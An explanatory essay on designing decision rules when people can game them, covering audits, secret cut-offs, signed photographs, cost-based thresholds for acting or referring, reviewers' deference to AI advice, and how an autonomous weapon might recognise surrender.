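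Whether people improve or fake also depends on how close they are to the cut-off. The model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) assumes that improvement takes more effort than manipulation but always works, while manipulation may fail. In this model, people just below the cut-off always choose manipulation. The same rule can also lead some people to improve and others to fake. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies applicants who meet a criterion in the easiest available way, honest or not. Finding the criteria that accept as many deserving applicants as possible and no undeserving ones is NP-hard.

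Improvement isn't always possible. For example, a thief can't become the owner of a stolen card. A paid reviewer can improve, but only by refusing the money, and extra activity doesn't change whether they took it.

### When an audit deters faking

An institution can also check claims and penalise people for false ones. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) work out how this changes the choice between faking and improving. In their example, a lender accepts applicants whose scores are high enough, and one applicant is a point short. The applicant can earn a credential, raise their income, fake a higher income, or overstate their assets. Acceptance is worth 1 to them, rejection 0, and getting caught −1, so the stakes (the difference between acceptance and getting caught) are 2.

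Faking takes some effort, and an audit adds an expected loss equal to the chance of detection times the stakes. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes and the stakes are 2, the audit adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to each fake.

| How the applicant gains the point | Effort | Price at 5% detection | Price at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
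| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant overstates their assets at 5 percent but earns the credential at 40 percent, although the scoring rule and the effort each option takes are unchanged.

The general condition is that faking stops when

*p* × *Δ* ≥ *D*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *Δ* is the stakes, and *D* is what the applicant saves by faking instead of improving. Faking assets saves 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so 20 percent detection is enough to stop it. Faking income saves 0.3, which takes 15 percent. The lender in the table could halve its detection rate and get the same result. It does have to check both claims, because an applicant who faces 20 percent detection on assets and 5 percent on income will fake the income for 0.4.

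If improving costs more than acceptance is worth, an applicant who doesn't fake will give up. *D* is then the whole profit from faking, which for assets is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and deterring it requires a detection rate of 40 percent. The audit keeps these applicants out but doesn't make any of them more creditworthy.

The lender could also make improvement cheaper. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) treats penalties and subsidies as two ways to shift the same balance, and points out that large fines can harm people whom an audit wrongly flags. In the table, a subsidy that cut the credential's price from 0.6 to 0.3 would make it as cheap as the cheapest fake when the detection rate is only 5 percent.

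On the review site, acceptance is worth 2. Suppose an owner caught with fake activity loses the account, which is worth another 2, so getting caught leaves the owner 4 worse off than succeeding. Detecting a quarter of fakes then adds 1 to the expected cost of faking. If each point of activity also costs 1, owners can afford to fake only 1 point instead of 2. Detecting half of fakes stops all owners from faking, even those who could buy the activity for almost nothing. A cut-off of 5 then makes 100 errors instead of 150, and genuine reviewers spend nothing.

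This works even when activity takes so little effort that no fixed cut-off is useful. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that audits are most valuable for cues like this one, which predict the state well, are easy to imitate, and have a maximum. When a cue has no maximum, an institution can often raise the cut-off until only the right people can reach it.

But the audit can't remove the last 100 errors, because it only confirms that the activity is real. An account with a real score between 4 and 6 is still equally likely to be paid or genuine. To do better, the site would have to check for payments, which sellers make in private.

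Audits also have little effect on people with little to lose. The owner of a throwaway account loses only the acceptance if caught, so the stakes are 2, and the site would have to detect every fake to deter all such owners. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when stakes vary and checks cost money, it is often best to deter the people with the most to lose and tolerate some faking by the rest. They use mathematical analysis and simulations, and they assume that people know the detection rates. They did not test whether real applicants respond this way.

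### Why more auditing can make things worse

Checks sometimes flag honest people as fakers. In this example, half of 1,000 applicants are qualified. The unqualified can fake the cue for 0.2, acceptance is worth 1, and the stakes are now 8. The audit flags an honest applicant one fifth as often as it catches a faker. The table applies Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formulas to these numbers.

| Share of fakes detected | What applicants do | Honest applicants flagged | Correct decisions |
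|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All the unqualified fake | 0 | 500 |
| 9% | All the unqualified fake | 9 | 536 |
| 10% | Nobody fakes | 10 | 990 |
| 50% | Nobody fakes | 50 | 950 |
| 70% | Nobody applies | 0 | 500 |

At 10 percent, faking costs as much as acceptance is worth, so it stops. Further checks deter no more fakers and only flag more honest people. Above 62.5 percent, qualified applicants expect to lose more from a false accusation than they would gain from acceptance, so they don't apply. Accuracy jumps sharply at 10 percent because all the unqualified applicants have the same costs. If their costs varied, accuracy would rise more gradually, but it would still peak and then fall.

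Applicants respond only to the product of detection and stakes, so the institution can get the same deterrence from 10 percent detection with stakes of 8 or 40 percent detection with stakes of 2. A firm that cares only about correct decisions and the cost of checking prefers the first option because it would make a quarter as many checks and wrongly flag 10 honest applicants instead of 40.

Those 10 people lose 8 each and the 40 lose 2 each, for a total of 80 either way. A social planner, who also counts the harm to the accused, prefers milder penalties only if the harm grows faster than the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that it does. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the harsher policy does four times as much total harm. The disagreement between firm and planner depends on this assumption, which seems reasonable because losing a career is probably more than ten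 times as bad as losing a tenth of a year's pay.

With harm of this form, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how profitable faking is. Suppose that checking everyone costs 0.1 per applicant, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1, and that the planner values the harm to each wrongly accused person at one eighth of the square of the stakes. The best stakes are then 4, with 20 percent detection. If faking became free, the planner would raise detection to 25 percent and keep the penalty the same. A firm would use the harshest penalty the law allows in both cases.

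### Keeping the rule secret

When an institution keeps its cut-off secret as a cheaper protection than audits, people guess the cut-off and aim for their guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. If this difference is positive, the institution would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

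Suppose everyone on the review site has a reach of 2 and believes the cut-off is a tenth of a point lower than it is. Owners who buy activity then stop just short of the real cut-off, and the site rejects them all.

| Actual cut-off | Errors if the site publishes it | Errors if everyone guesses 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 150 |

Secrecy helps when the cut-off is 5, because the site chose that cut-off without allowing for faking, and the wrong guess stops the fakers. At 7, the site has set the cut-off higher because it expects genuine reviewers to buy their way over it. When they fall short, it rejects half of them. At 6, secrecy leaves the number of errors unchanged, but the site now rejects 100 genuine reviewers instead of accepting 100 paid ones.

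Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, using a classifier designed to allow for faking. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than a real applicant would see. The harm fell mainly on deserving applicants who knew few other borrowers and so guessed badly.

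Secrecy can also keep the institution from learning. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a repeated game in which people who can't see the current rule respond to an average of past ones. This can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* rises with the weight people give to older rules. When *γ* is 0.9, the worst-case number is ten times as high.

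Revealing part of the rule can work better than revealing all or none of it. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, describe a firm that announces two possible topics for a coding interview but will test only one. Suppose the job is worth 2 and learning a topic costs 1.2. If the firm says which topic it will test, a candidate who knows neither can prepare for 1.2. If it doesn't, that candidate would have to learn both for 2.4, which is more than the job is worth, and so gives up. Someone who already knows one topic can still learn the other for 1.2. Unlike under full secrecy, candidates know what would guarantee success. The model assumes that candidates prepare for the worst case, but someone willing to gamble might learn only one topic. Hikri and Rosenfeld also find that too much ambiguity can lower accuracy, because it discourages deserving people as well.

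*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that serious gaming is usually possible only when a system relies on weak stand-ins for what it is meant to measure. The application letters are a partial counterexample, because they were a strong stand-in for ability until they became much easier to write. The paper still makes a useful practical suggestion, which is that an institution that won't publish the exploitable parts of its rule can disclose them to an outside auditor. The auditor could then check the rule for mistakes without showing fakers how to exploit it.

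### Cues that people must fake separately

A second cue helps most when the trick that fakes the first cue doesn't also change the second. At a supermarket self-checkout, a scanner reads the barcode and a scale weighs the item. If a customer sticks the label from a packet of crisps on a bottle of wine, the scanner registers crisps, but the bottle weighs too much. A second scanner wouldn't help, because it would read the same false label. The scale also fails if the label comes from a cheaper bottle of the same weight.

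Ordinary test data can make two sensors look more independent than they are. If each fails independently 1 percent of the time, both fail in about one of every 10,000 readings. That figure doesn't apply when someone has found a trick that fools both. A builder therefore has to list the likely tricks and work out which sensors each one would affect.

The rule must also require the cues to agree. The lender added its cues together, so the applicant could make up the missing point by faking whichever cue was easiest to fake. Suppose instead that the lender requires one more point of income and one more of assets, and that the applicant can't get either honestly. Faking both takes 0.5 in effort and gives the lender two chances to catch the applicant. If the checks are independent, detecting about 13 percent of fakes on each cue leaves the applicant with nothing to gain from faking. But if a single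 forged bank statement fakes both cues for 0.3 in effort, with one chance of detection, the lender must detect 35 percent of fakes to have the same effect.

Requiring two cues also wrongly rejects more honest people than requiring one. If each cue wrongly rejects 5 percent of them and the errors are independent, requiring both rejects almost 10 percent.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a review platform can rank restaurants by their ratings and by how many people visit. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to turn up, but each payment raises only one cue, while better food raises both. Giving weight to both cues makes better food a more attractive investment, and the platform doesn't have to reject a restaurant for scoring low on one of them.

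### Signed recordings

A camera can also attach proof of a recording's origin. It computes a short number, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so the signature is no longer valid for the file.

The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its signed records, called Content Credentials, can also list later edits. In 2023, Leica released the first camera with the system built in, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached credentials to every photo from their standard camera app since 2025. A California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to show such information from January 2027, and camera and phone makers to offer it on new devices from 2028.

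The records often don't reach the viewer. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it wasn't real.

Cameras have also signed pictures they shouldn't have. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode would sign an image from another source. The Russian company ElcomSoft had extracted the secret keys from older Canon and Nikon systems in 2010 and 2011, which let it sign forgeries that passed the makers' own checks. A faker may not need a flaw, since a working camera will sign a photograph of a high-quality screen. Depth sensors can make that harder if the camera signs their readings too.

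A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake as long as most genuine pictures lack one too. Suppose half of all pictures are fake, 10 percent of genuine ones carry a valid signature, and no fakes do. Fakes then make up 50 of every 95 unsigned pictures, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent of all pictures.

A valid signature shows that a device holding a certain key signed this exact file. If the key is safe and the camera works as intended, the viewer can also conclude that the light recorded in the file reached the lens. But what the scene means depends on facts outside the frame. For example, a reviewer might upload a signed photograph of a kettle in their kitchen, with the correct date and place. The photograph shows that the kettle was there, which makes it harder to review a product without having had one. But a seller who sends out free kettles in return for praise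 will get photographs that are just as authentic.

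## Setting the rule for acting, refusing and referring

A signed photograph of a kettle makes it more likely that a review is honest but doesn't prove it. The review site still has to decide what to do when it is, say, 80 percent sure that an account is paid, and the right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The label "paid" might justify moving a review down the page but not closing the account. So the classifier should supply a probability, and the site should choose the action separately.

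### The probability at which to act

Let *p* be the probability that an account is paid, *F* the cost of a false alarm (closing a genuine account) and *M* the cost of a miss (leaving a paid one open). Closing the account has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving it open has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Closing is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm does 20 units of harm and a miss does 1, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. The site should leave open an account that is 90 percent likely to be paid, because closing it would do 2 units of harm on average and leaving it open would do 0.9. For a milder action, such as moving a review down the page, a false alarm might do only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold would be one half.

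The threshold can also differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a payment earns 2 percent of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 percent, so it should refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate.

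### When to refer a case

Now suppose the site can also refer an account to staff at a cost of 0.5, and that staff always find the right answer. The site should choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

| Probability that the account is paid | Leave open | Close | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **0.30** | 14.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 | **0.50** |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | **0.50** |
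| 0.99 | 0.99 | **0.20** | 0.50 |

Referring an account has a lower expected loss than leaving it open when *p* is above 0.5, and a lower expected loss than closing it when 20 × (1 − *p*) is above 0.5, or *p* is below 0.975. So the site should refer every account with *p* between 0.5 and 0.975. In the version of the reviewer example where scores follow bell curves, these are the accounts with activity scores between about 2.25 and 5, roughly 200 of the 600.

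If both mistakes cost 1 and referral costs *c*, Chow's rule (1970) is to refer when *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. With *c* at 0.2, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, so a builder should work mostly on making the probabilities accurate near the two thresholds. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs and gives the condition for a referral band to exist. With costs of 20 and 1, referral has to cost less than 20/21. Otherwise, for any *p*, either acting or refusing is at least as good as referring.

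### Rare states and false alarms

When a state is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million items are hostile, and a detector flags 99 percent of the hostile items and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The last column shows the results if attackers learn to disguise half of the hostile items.

| | 99% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile items flagged | 990 | 500 |
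| Harmless items flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Hostile items missed | 10 | 500 |

The disguises multiply misses by fifty but reduce alarms by less than 5 percent, so an operator who monitors only the number of alarms would probably not notice the increase in misses.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows how good a flag has to be at each base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 99. Multiplying the odds that an item is hostile by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. The odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 999. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, acting requires a probability of 20/21, and the ratio would have to be 19,980. That allows only about one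 false alarm per 20,000 harmless items.

Pollanen applies this to tools that American courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Between 2 and 5 percent of defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony in that period. At 3 percent, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Published evaluations suggest that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6, so only about 6 to 16 percent of their flags would be right. Rescaling the scores without reordering people can't fix this, because each cut-off, once rescaled too, still flags the same people.

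The same problem affects checks on citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2 percent of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Newer models may do better, but their share of false alarms will still depend on how common bad citations are. Detectors ranked by likelihood ratio stay in the same order at every base rate, so a benchmark can show which one to choose without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

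Test results often hide the problem because test sets tend to contain equal numbers of each class. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the detector's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If a detector trained on balanced data gives an item a 99 percent chance of being hostile, the corrected chance is 9 percent when only one item in a thousand is hostile.

It can be right to act on alarms even when most of them are false. If a miss did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, it would be right to act whenever the chance of a real threat was above about 1 percent. But people have to respond to the alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. If a detector caught both but also raised 100 false alarms, only about 2 percent of its alarms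 would be real. Drawing on studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm long before false warnings become that common, when about half are false.

A second check that uses few resources can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 91 percent of the items that both checks flag are hostile. Another option is to wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

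### Why calibration stops holding

All these rules need probabilities that match real frequencies. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the cases it rates at 70 percent, 70 percent are in the state. Developers usually calibrate a classifier by comparing its scores with past cases and adjusting the scores. This works only if new cases resemble the old ones.

On the review site, five sixths of the accounts scoring at least 5 were genuine before the site published 5 as its cut-off. Everyone within 2 points of the cut-off then bought activity, and only two thirds of the accepted accounts were genuine. Elkan's correction wouldn't account for this, because it adjusts for changes in the share of paid accounts, which is still half. It assumes that the cues within each class stay the same, and faking changes the cues.

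Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, tested how much this matters for conformal prediction, a method that gives a range of answers instead of a single one. To get ranges that contain the truth 90 percent of the time, the method makes them wide enough to cover 90 percent of the errors on past cases. In tests on real credit data with simulated manipulation, ranges based on the old data contained the truth well under 90 percent of the time as manipulation increased. When the researchers retrained and recalibrated the model on data collected after people had responded, coverage stayed close to 90 percent, but the ranges became noticeably wider.

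They also prove that how much extra data this can take depends on *L*, which again measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If *L* is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *L*)², which is 4 when *L* is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and informative ranges in every such setting. More data won't help then, so the institution has to weaken people's responses, for instance with audits.

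An institution can also change its rule in small steps. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with a threshold certain to be safe, such as lending to nobody, and loosens it gradually. Before each step, the procedure estimates the error rate at the new threshold from current data, then adds a margin for sampling error and another for how people may respond. Suppose the limit is 10 percent. A small step with an estimated error rate of 5 percent and margins of 2 and 2.5 points is allowed, because the total is 9.5 percent. A step twice as large, with an estimate of 6 percent and margins of 2 and 5 points, is not allowed because the total is 13 percent.

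The second margin depends on how strongly people respond, which the institution usually has to guess. The procedure also needs true outcomes at every step. A lender that starts by refusing everyone won't learn who would have repaid, so it would need another source of data to begin.

Calibration isn't enough when predictions influence outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs a case in which a forecast of 50 percent makes an event happen 51 percent of the time, while a forecast of 0 percent makes it happen 1 percent of the time. Both forecasts are off by one percentage point, but the first is almost useless for predicting any single outcome.

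### Abstaining when people can fake

A referral band also changes how far people have to move their cues. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, October 2025) studies this with scores spread evenly from −2 to 2. Everyone above 0 is qualified, and the classifier accepts scores above 0. It can also abstain on scores within a distance *T* of 0. People gain 1 from acceptance and nothing from abstention, and if they fake a score, they lose an amount that rises with the square of how far they move it.

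Suppose people can profitably raise their scores by up to 1 point. Without abstention, everyone from −1 to 0 fakes a score of 0, and the classifier wrongly accepts them. They are a quarter of the population, so if each error adds 1 to the loss, the average loss is 0.25. With *T* at 1, a faker has to reach 1, which is too far for anyone below 0, so the unqualified people stop faking and the classifier abstains on that same quarter. If each abstention adds 0.3 to the loss, the average falls to 0.075. However, qualified people between 0 and 1 now have to fake a higher score to be accepted.

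Abstention deters less when faking is easy. If people can move 3 points, the best band halves the number of unqualified fakers, but those who still fake have to move further, so the average amount of faking by unqualified people, counting those who don't fake as zero, rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If people can move more than 4 points, abstention doesn't reduce the decider's losses. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the decider worse off, but this is because the decider can always choose never to abstain.

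The model also keeps the classifier fixed. In the example with a reach of 1, a decider who could raise the cut-off from 0 to 1 would make no errors and never need to abstain. The result is therefore most useful to someone who can't change the classifier, perhaps because a supplier provides it. The full solution covers only one evenly spread cue, and nobody has tested it on real applicants.

### Several stages with small steps

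In May 2026, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, by Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, extended the idea to a series of tests at successive levels. At each level, the classifier can promote people, demote them, or abstain and leave them where they are. People can raise their score by improving or by faking, and faking takes less effort per point.

Improvement can still cost less than faking over time because most of it carries over to the next test. In one simulation, a point of improvement costs 0.80, a point of faking costs 0.75, and people keep 90 percent of their skill from one round to the next. Gaining a point of real skill costs 0.80 once, and maintaining it costs 0.08 a round. Faking a point costs 0.75 every round, so improvement has the lower total cost by the second round.

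The steps between levels have to be small, or the effort needed for the next promotion won't seem worthwhile. In the simulations, dividing the same range into more levels increased the advantage of never faking. Improvement may not be worthwhile if faking takes far less effort or the reward for promotion is very large. A little improvement can also make the classifier less accurate, because it lets people who mostly fake reach more levels where they can fake.

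The proofs compare people who never fake with people who never improve, both of whom consider only the next reward. Huang and colleagues also simulated people who plan ahead, and found that they could prefer improving to faking even when improving was harder.

### What human reviewers add

The calculation for referral assumed that staff always find the right answer. In practice they see the machine's label and are often short of time. If the detector's 10,980 alarms all arrive in one day and ten people each work eight hours, they have about 26 seconds per alarm.

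In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then gave a final answer. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but the system would have done better alone. People failed to correct many of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers.

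People changed their answers more often with 2 seconds to look than with 10. On pairs that the system got wrong, seeing the system's answer reduced people's accuracy by 44 percent of its initial level with 2 seconds and by 31 percent with 10. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but each condition contained only two such pairs, so time pressure could still make people accept more errors. The participants were members of the public, not trained examiners.

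Experts show the same tendency, though sometimes much less strongly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice at least two weeks later. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgement about 7 percent of the time. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

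*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists that found a much stronger effect. The radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures don't show how often radiologists would be misled in normal work.

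Incentives probably explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that deference was weak or absent in studies where experts did familiar tasks. Many of the studies that did find deference used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when each correction took extra work.

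These errors narrow the range in which referral is worthwhile. Suppose staff time still costs 0.5, but staff also wrongly close 20 percent of the genuine accounts they receive because they trust the machine's flag. Referral now costs 0.5 + 4 × (1 − *p*), and the band shrinks from 0.5–0.975 to about 0.9–0.97. If staff wrongly closed more than 47.5 percent of these accounts, referral would never be worthwhile. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions.

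Warnings alone may not help much. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified images of cells with advice that was wrong for one type of image. People who had been warned made errors on 32 percent of these images, compared with 35 percent for those who hadn't been warned and 4 percent for those who received no advice. In a second phase, however, the warned group made fewer of these errors than the unwarned group, at 15 percent compared with 24 percent.

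Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first may help more. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept 84 percent of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but also kept 41 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different from the other group's.

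A builder can measure how much reviewers defer to the classifier by adding mislabeled cases with known answers to the queue. Reviewers also need evidence the classifier didn't have, since more time with the same activity score doesn't help.

### A default for the deadline

Some referred cases will still be undecided when time runs out. The queue may be too long, and even when it is short, Buridan's principle implies some risk of a late decision. The designer should choose what happens to these cases, since they will have an outcome either way. For example, a card payment that gets no answer will either go through or fail.

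Once referral is no longer possible, the original two-way rule applies. With losses of 20 and 1, the site should leave an undecided account open if *p* is below 0.95 and close it otherwise. It can store this default when it refers the case, so nobody has to work it out at the deadline. A temporary measure, such as holding a review for another day, may be better than either if it does little harm and the site can undo it. But waiting isn't always safe, as at the railway crossing.

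People can also exploit the default for reviews that staff don't read in time. Suppose the site publishes any referred review that staff haven't read within a day, and staff read only 60 percent by then. Even if they catch every paid review they read, a paid review in the queue has a 40 percent chance of publication. If publication is worth 2, a place in the queue is worth 0.8, and paid reviewers will buy activity to get one. They could also flood the queue to improve their chances. Holding unread reviews instead removes that incentive, but a seller could then flood the queue to delay honest criticism.

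### Two thresholds to stop flickering

When a system judges the same case repeatedly, small changes in the evidence can switch its action on and off. A thermostat avoids this with what engineers call *hysteresis*. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leaves it as it is in between.

The review site could do the same when it hides an account's reviews. In this example, it recalculates each day the probability that the account is paid.

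| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Hide above 0.95 | shown | hidden | hidden | shown | hidden | shown | shown |
| Hide above 0.975, show again below 0.90 | shown | shown | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown |

The reviews switch four times in a week with one threshold and twice with two. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the usual daily noise, but a very wide gap makes the site slow to respond when the evidence really changes.

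The verdict still changes abruptly, and it now depends on the account's history. The probability is the same on days 1 and 4, but the site shows the reviews on day 1 and hides them on day 4. The site should be able to explain the difference to the account's owner.

Fakers may also benefit from the gap between the two thresholds. If an account needs an activity score of 6 to be accepted but stays accepted until the score falls below 5, a paid reviewer can buy enough activity to reach 6 and then pay only to stay at 5. Two thresholds also don't help when the site can't undo the action, because it can never use the second one. If it has time to wait, it could instead require several high readings in a row before acting.

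## A worked case: recognising surrender by sensor

The US Defense Department defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition covers both the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles and drones that look for people. The hardest case is a weapon that attacks soldiers, because soldiers can surrender. Nobody can undo a strike, so the weapon has to classify a person with raised hands correctly the first time.

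### What the law protects

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 41 protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", if they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Attackers must spare anyone they recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering. The older Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid orders to leave no survivors.

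Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. This is a form of *perfidy*, the abuse of protections that the law grants. Ordinary tricks such as camouflage and decoys are lawful.

The state therefore holds when a person has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and is neither fighting nor escaping. Part of this is a matter of degree, because "clearly" has no exact threshold. As someone's hands rise from their waist to above their head, the weapon's label has to change at a particular height, but a lawyer who knew every fact might still be unsure about the heights in between.

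### What the cues mean in context

Most of the cues are easy to describe but have several possible meanings.

| Cue | Context that suggests surrender | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Raised hands | The person has left cover and holds nothing | Celebrating, or signalling to comrades |
| White flag | The whole unit has stopped firing | A request to talk, or a sheet on a washing line |
| Dropped weapon | The person steps away from it | A wound, a jam, or a change of weapon |
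| Halted tank | The gun points backwards and the crew has climbed out | A breakdown, or an ambush |

Smoke and distance add a sensory gap to the semantic one in the last column.

The conventions also vary between types of unit. The tank crew's routine comes from *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015), which also describes how submarines surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag while the crew goes on deck. Sparrow, a philosopher, says aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) cites the Red Cross commentary on the treaty to say that they can waggle their wings. A designer would have to settle such disagreements before writing any code.

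### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts with perception. A program can identify a tank or a soldier more easily than it can tell whether the soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands. Sparrow wrote that even the best vision systems of 2015 couldn't recognise objects reliably from a moving platform in varied conditions. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so this part of the argument is now weaker.

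Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, because signals vary and the two sides may understand them differently. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. These intentions matter because surrendering is like making a promise, in that giving the signal sincerely is what changes the person's status, so that they are no longer a lawful target.

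The last step is recognising feigned surrender. A soldier may lawfully attack people who seem to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending, so the weapon would have to tell a real intention to surrender from a false one. If a unit raises its hands and then opens fire, a weapon might well detect the trick. But if the same unit raises its hands again an hour later, the weapon has to judge whether the surrender is real this time.

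Sparrow concludes that in many settings machines may not be able to recognise surrender reliably for years or decades, even by the standard of ordinary soldiers. The argument doesn't rule out that they could eventually do so.

### Why an easy signal is a problem

A signal simple enough for a machine to recognise is usually easy to fake. Suppose 100 soldiers are within range of a drone that recognises every gesture perfectly. Ten want to surrender, and the other 90 will do whatever makes the drone fly on, as long as they can still fight afterwards. Under the strictest rule below, assume that two of the ten can't comply because they are wounded or pinned down, and that five of the 90 can comply and still fight because they have another weapon nearby.

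| When the drone holds fire | Surrendering people it attacks | Fighters who escape by faking |
|---|---|---|
| For anyone with raised hands | 0 | 90 |
| Never | 10 | 0 |
| Only for people who drop their weapon and walk into the open | 2 | 5 |

Better vision wouldn't change these numbers. The strict rule does well because a fighter loses more by disarming than someone who has finished fighting. But following it still means attacking two people whom the law protects, since Article 41 doesn't require people to walk anywhere to be protected. If nine in ten raised hands are fake, an operator may also argue that it is reasonable to treat any raised hand as fake, and acting on that argument would kill the people who are really surrendering.

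Human soldiers can defend against faked surrender by taking prisoners, which a drone cannot do. Someone who pretends to surrender to an infantry platoon will probably lose their weapon and spend the war in a camp, but with a drone they only have to wait for it to leave.

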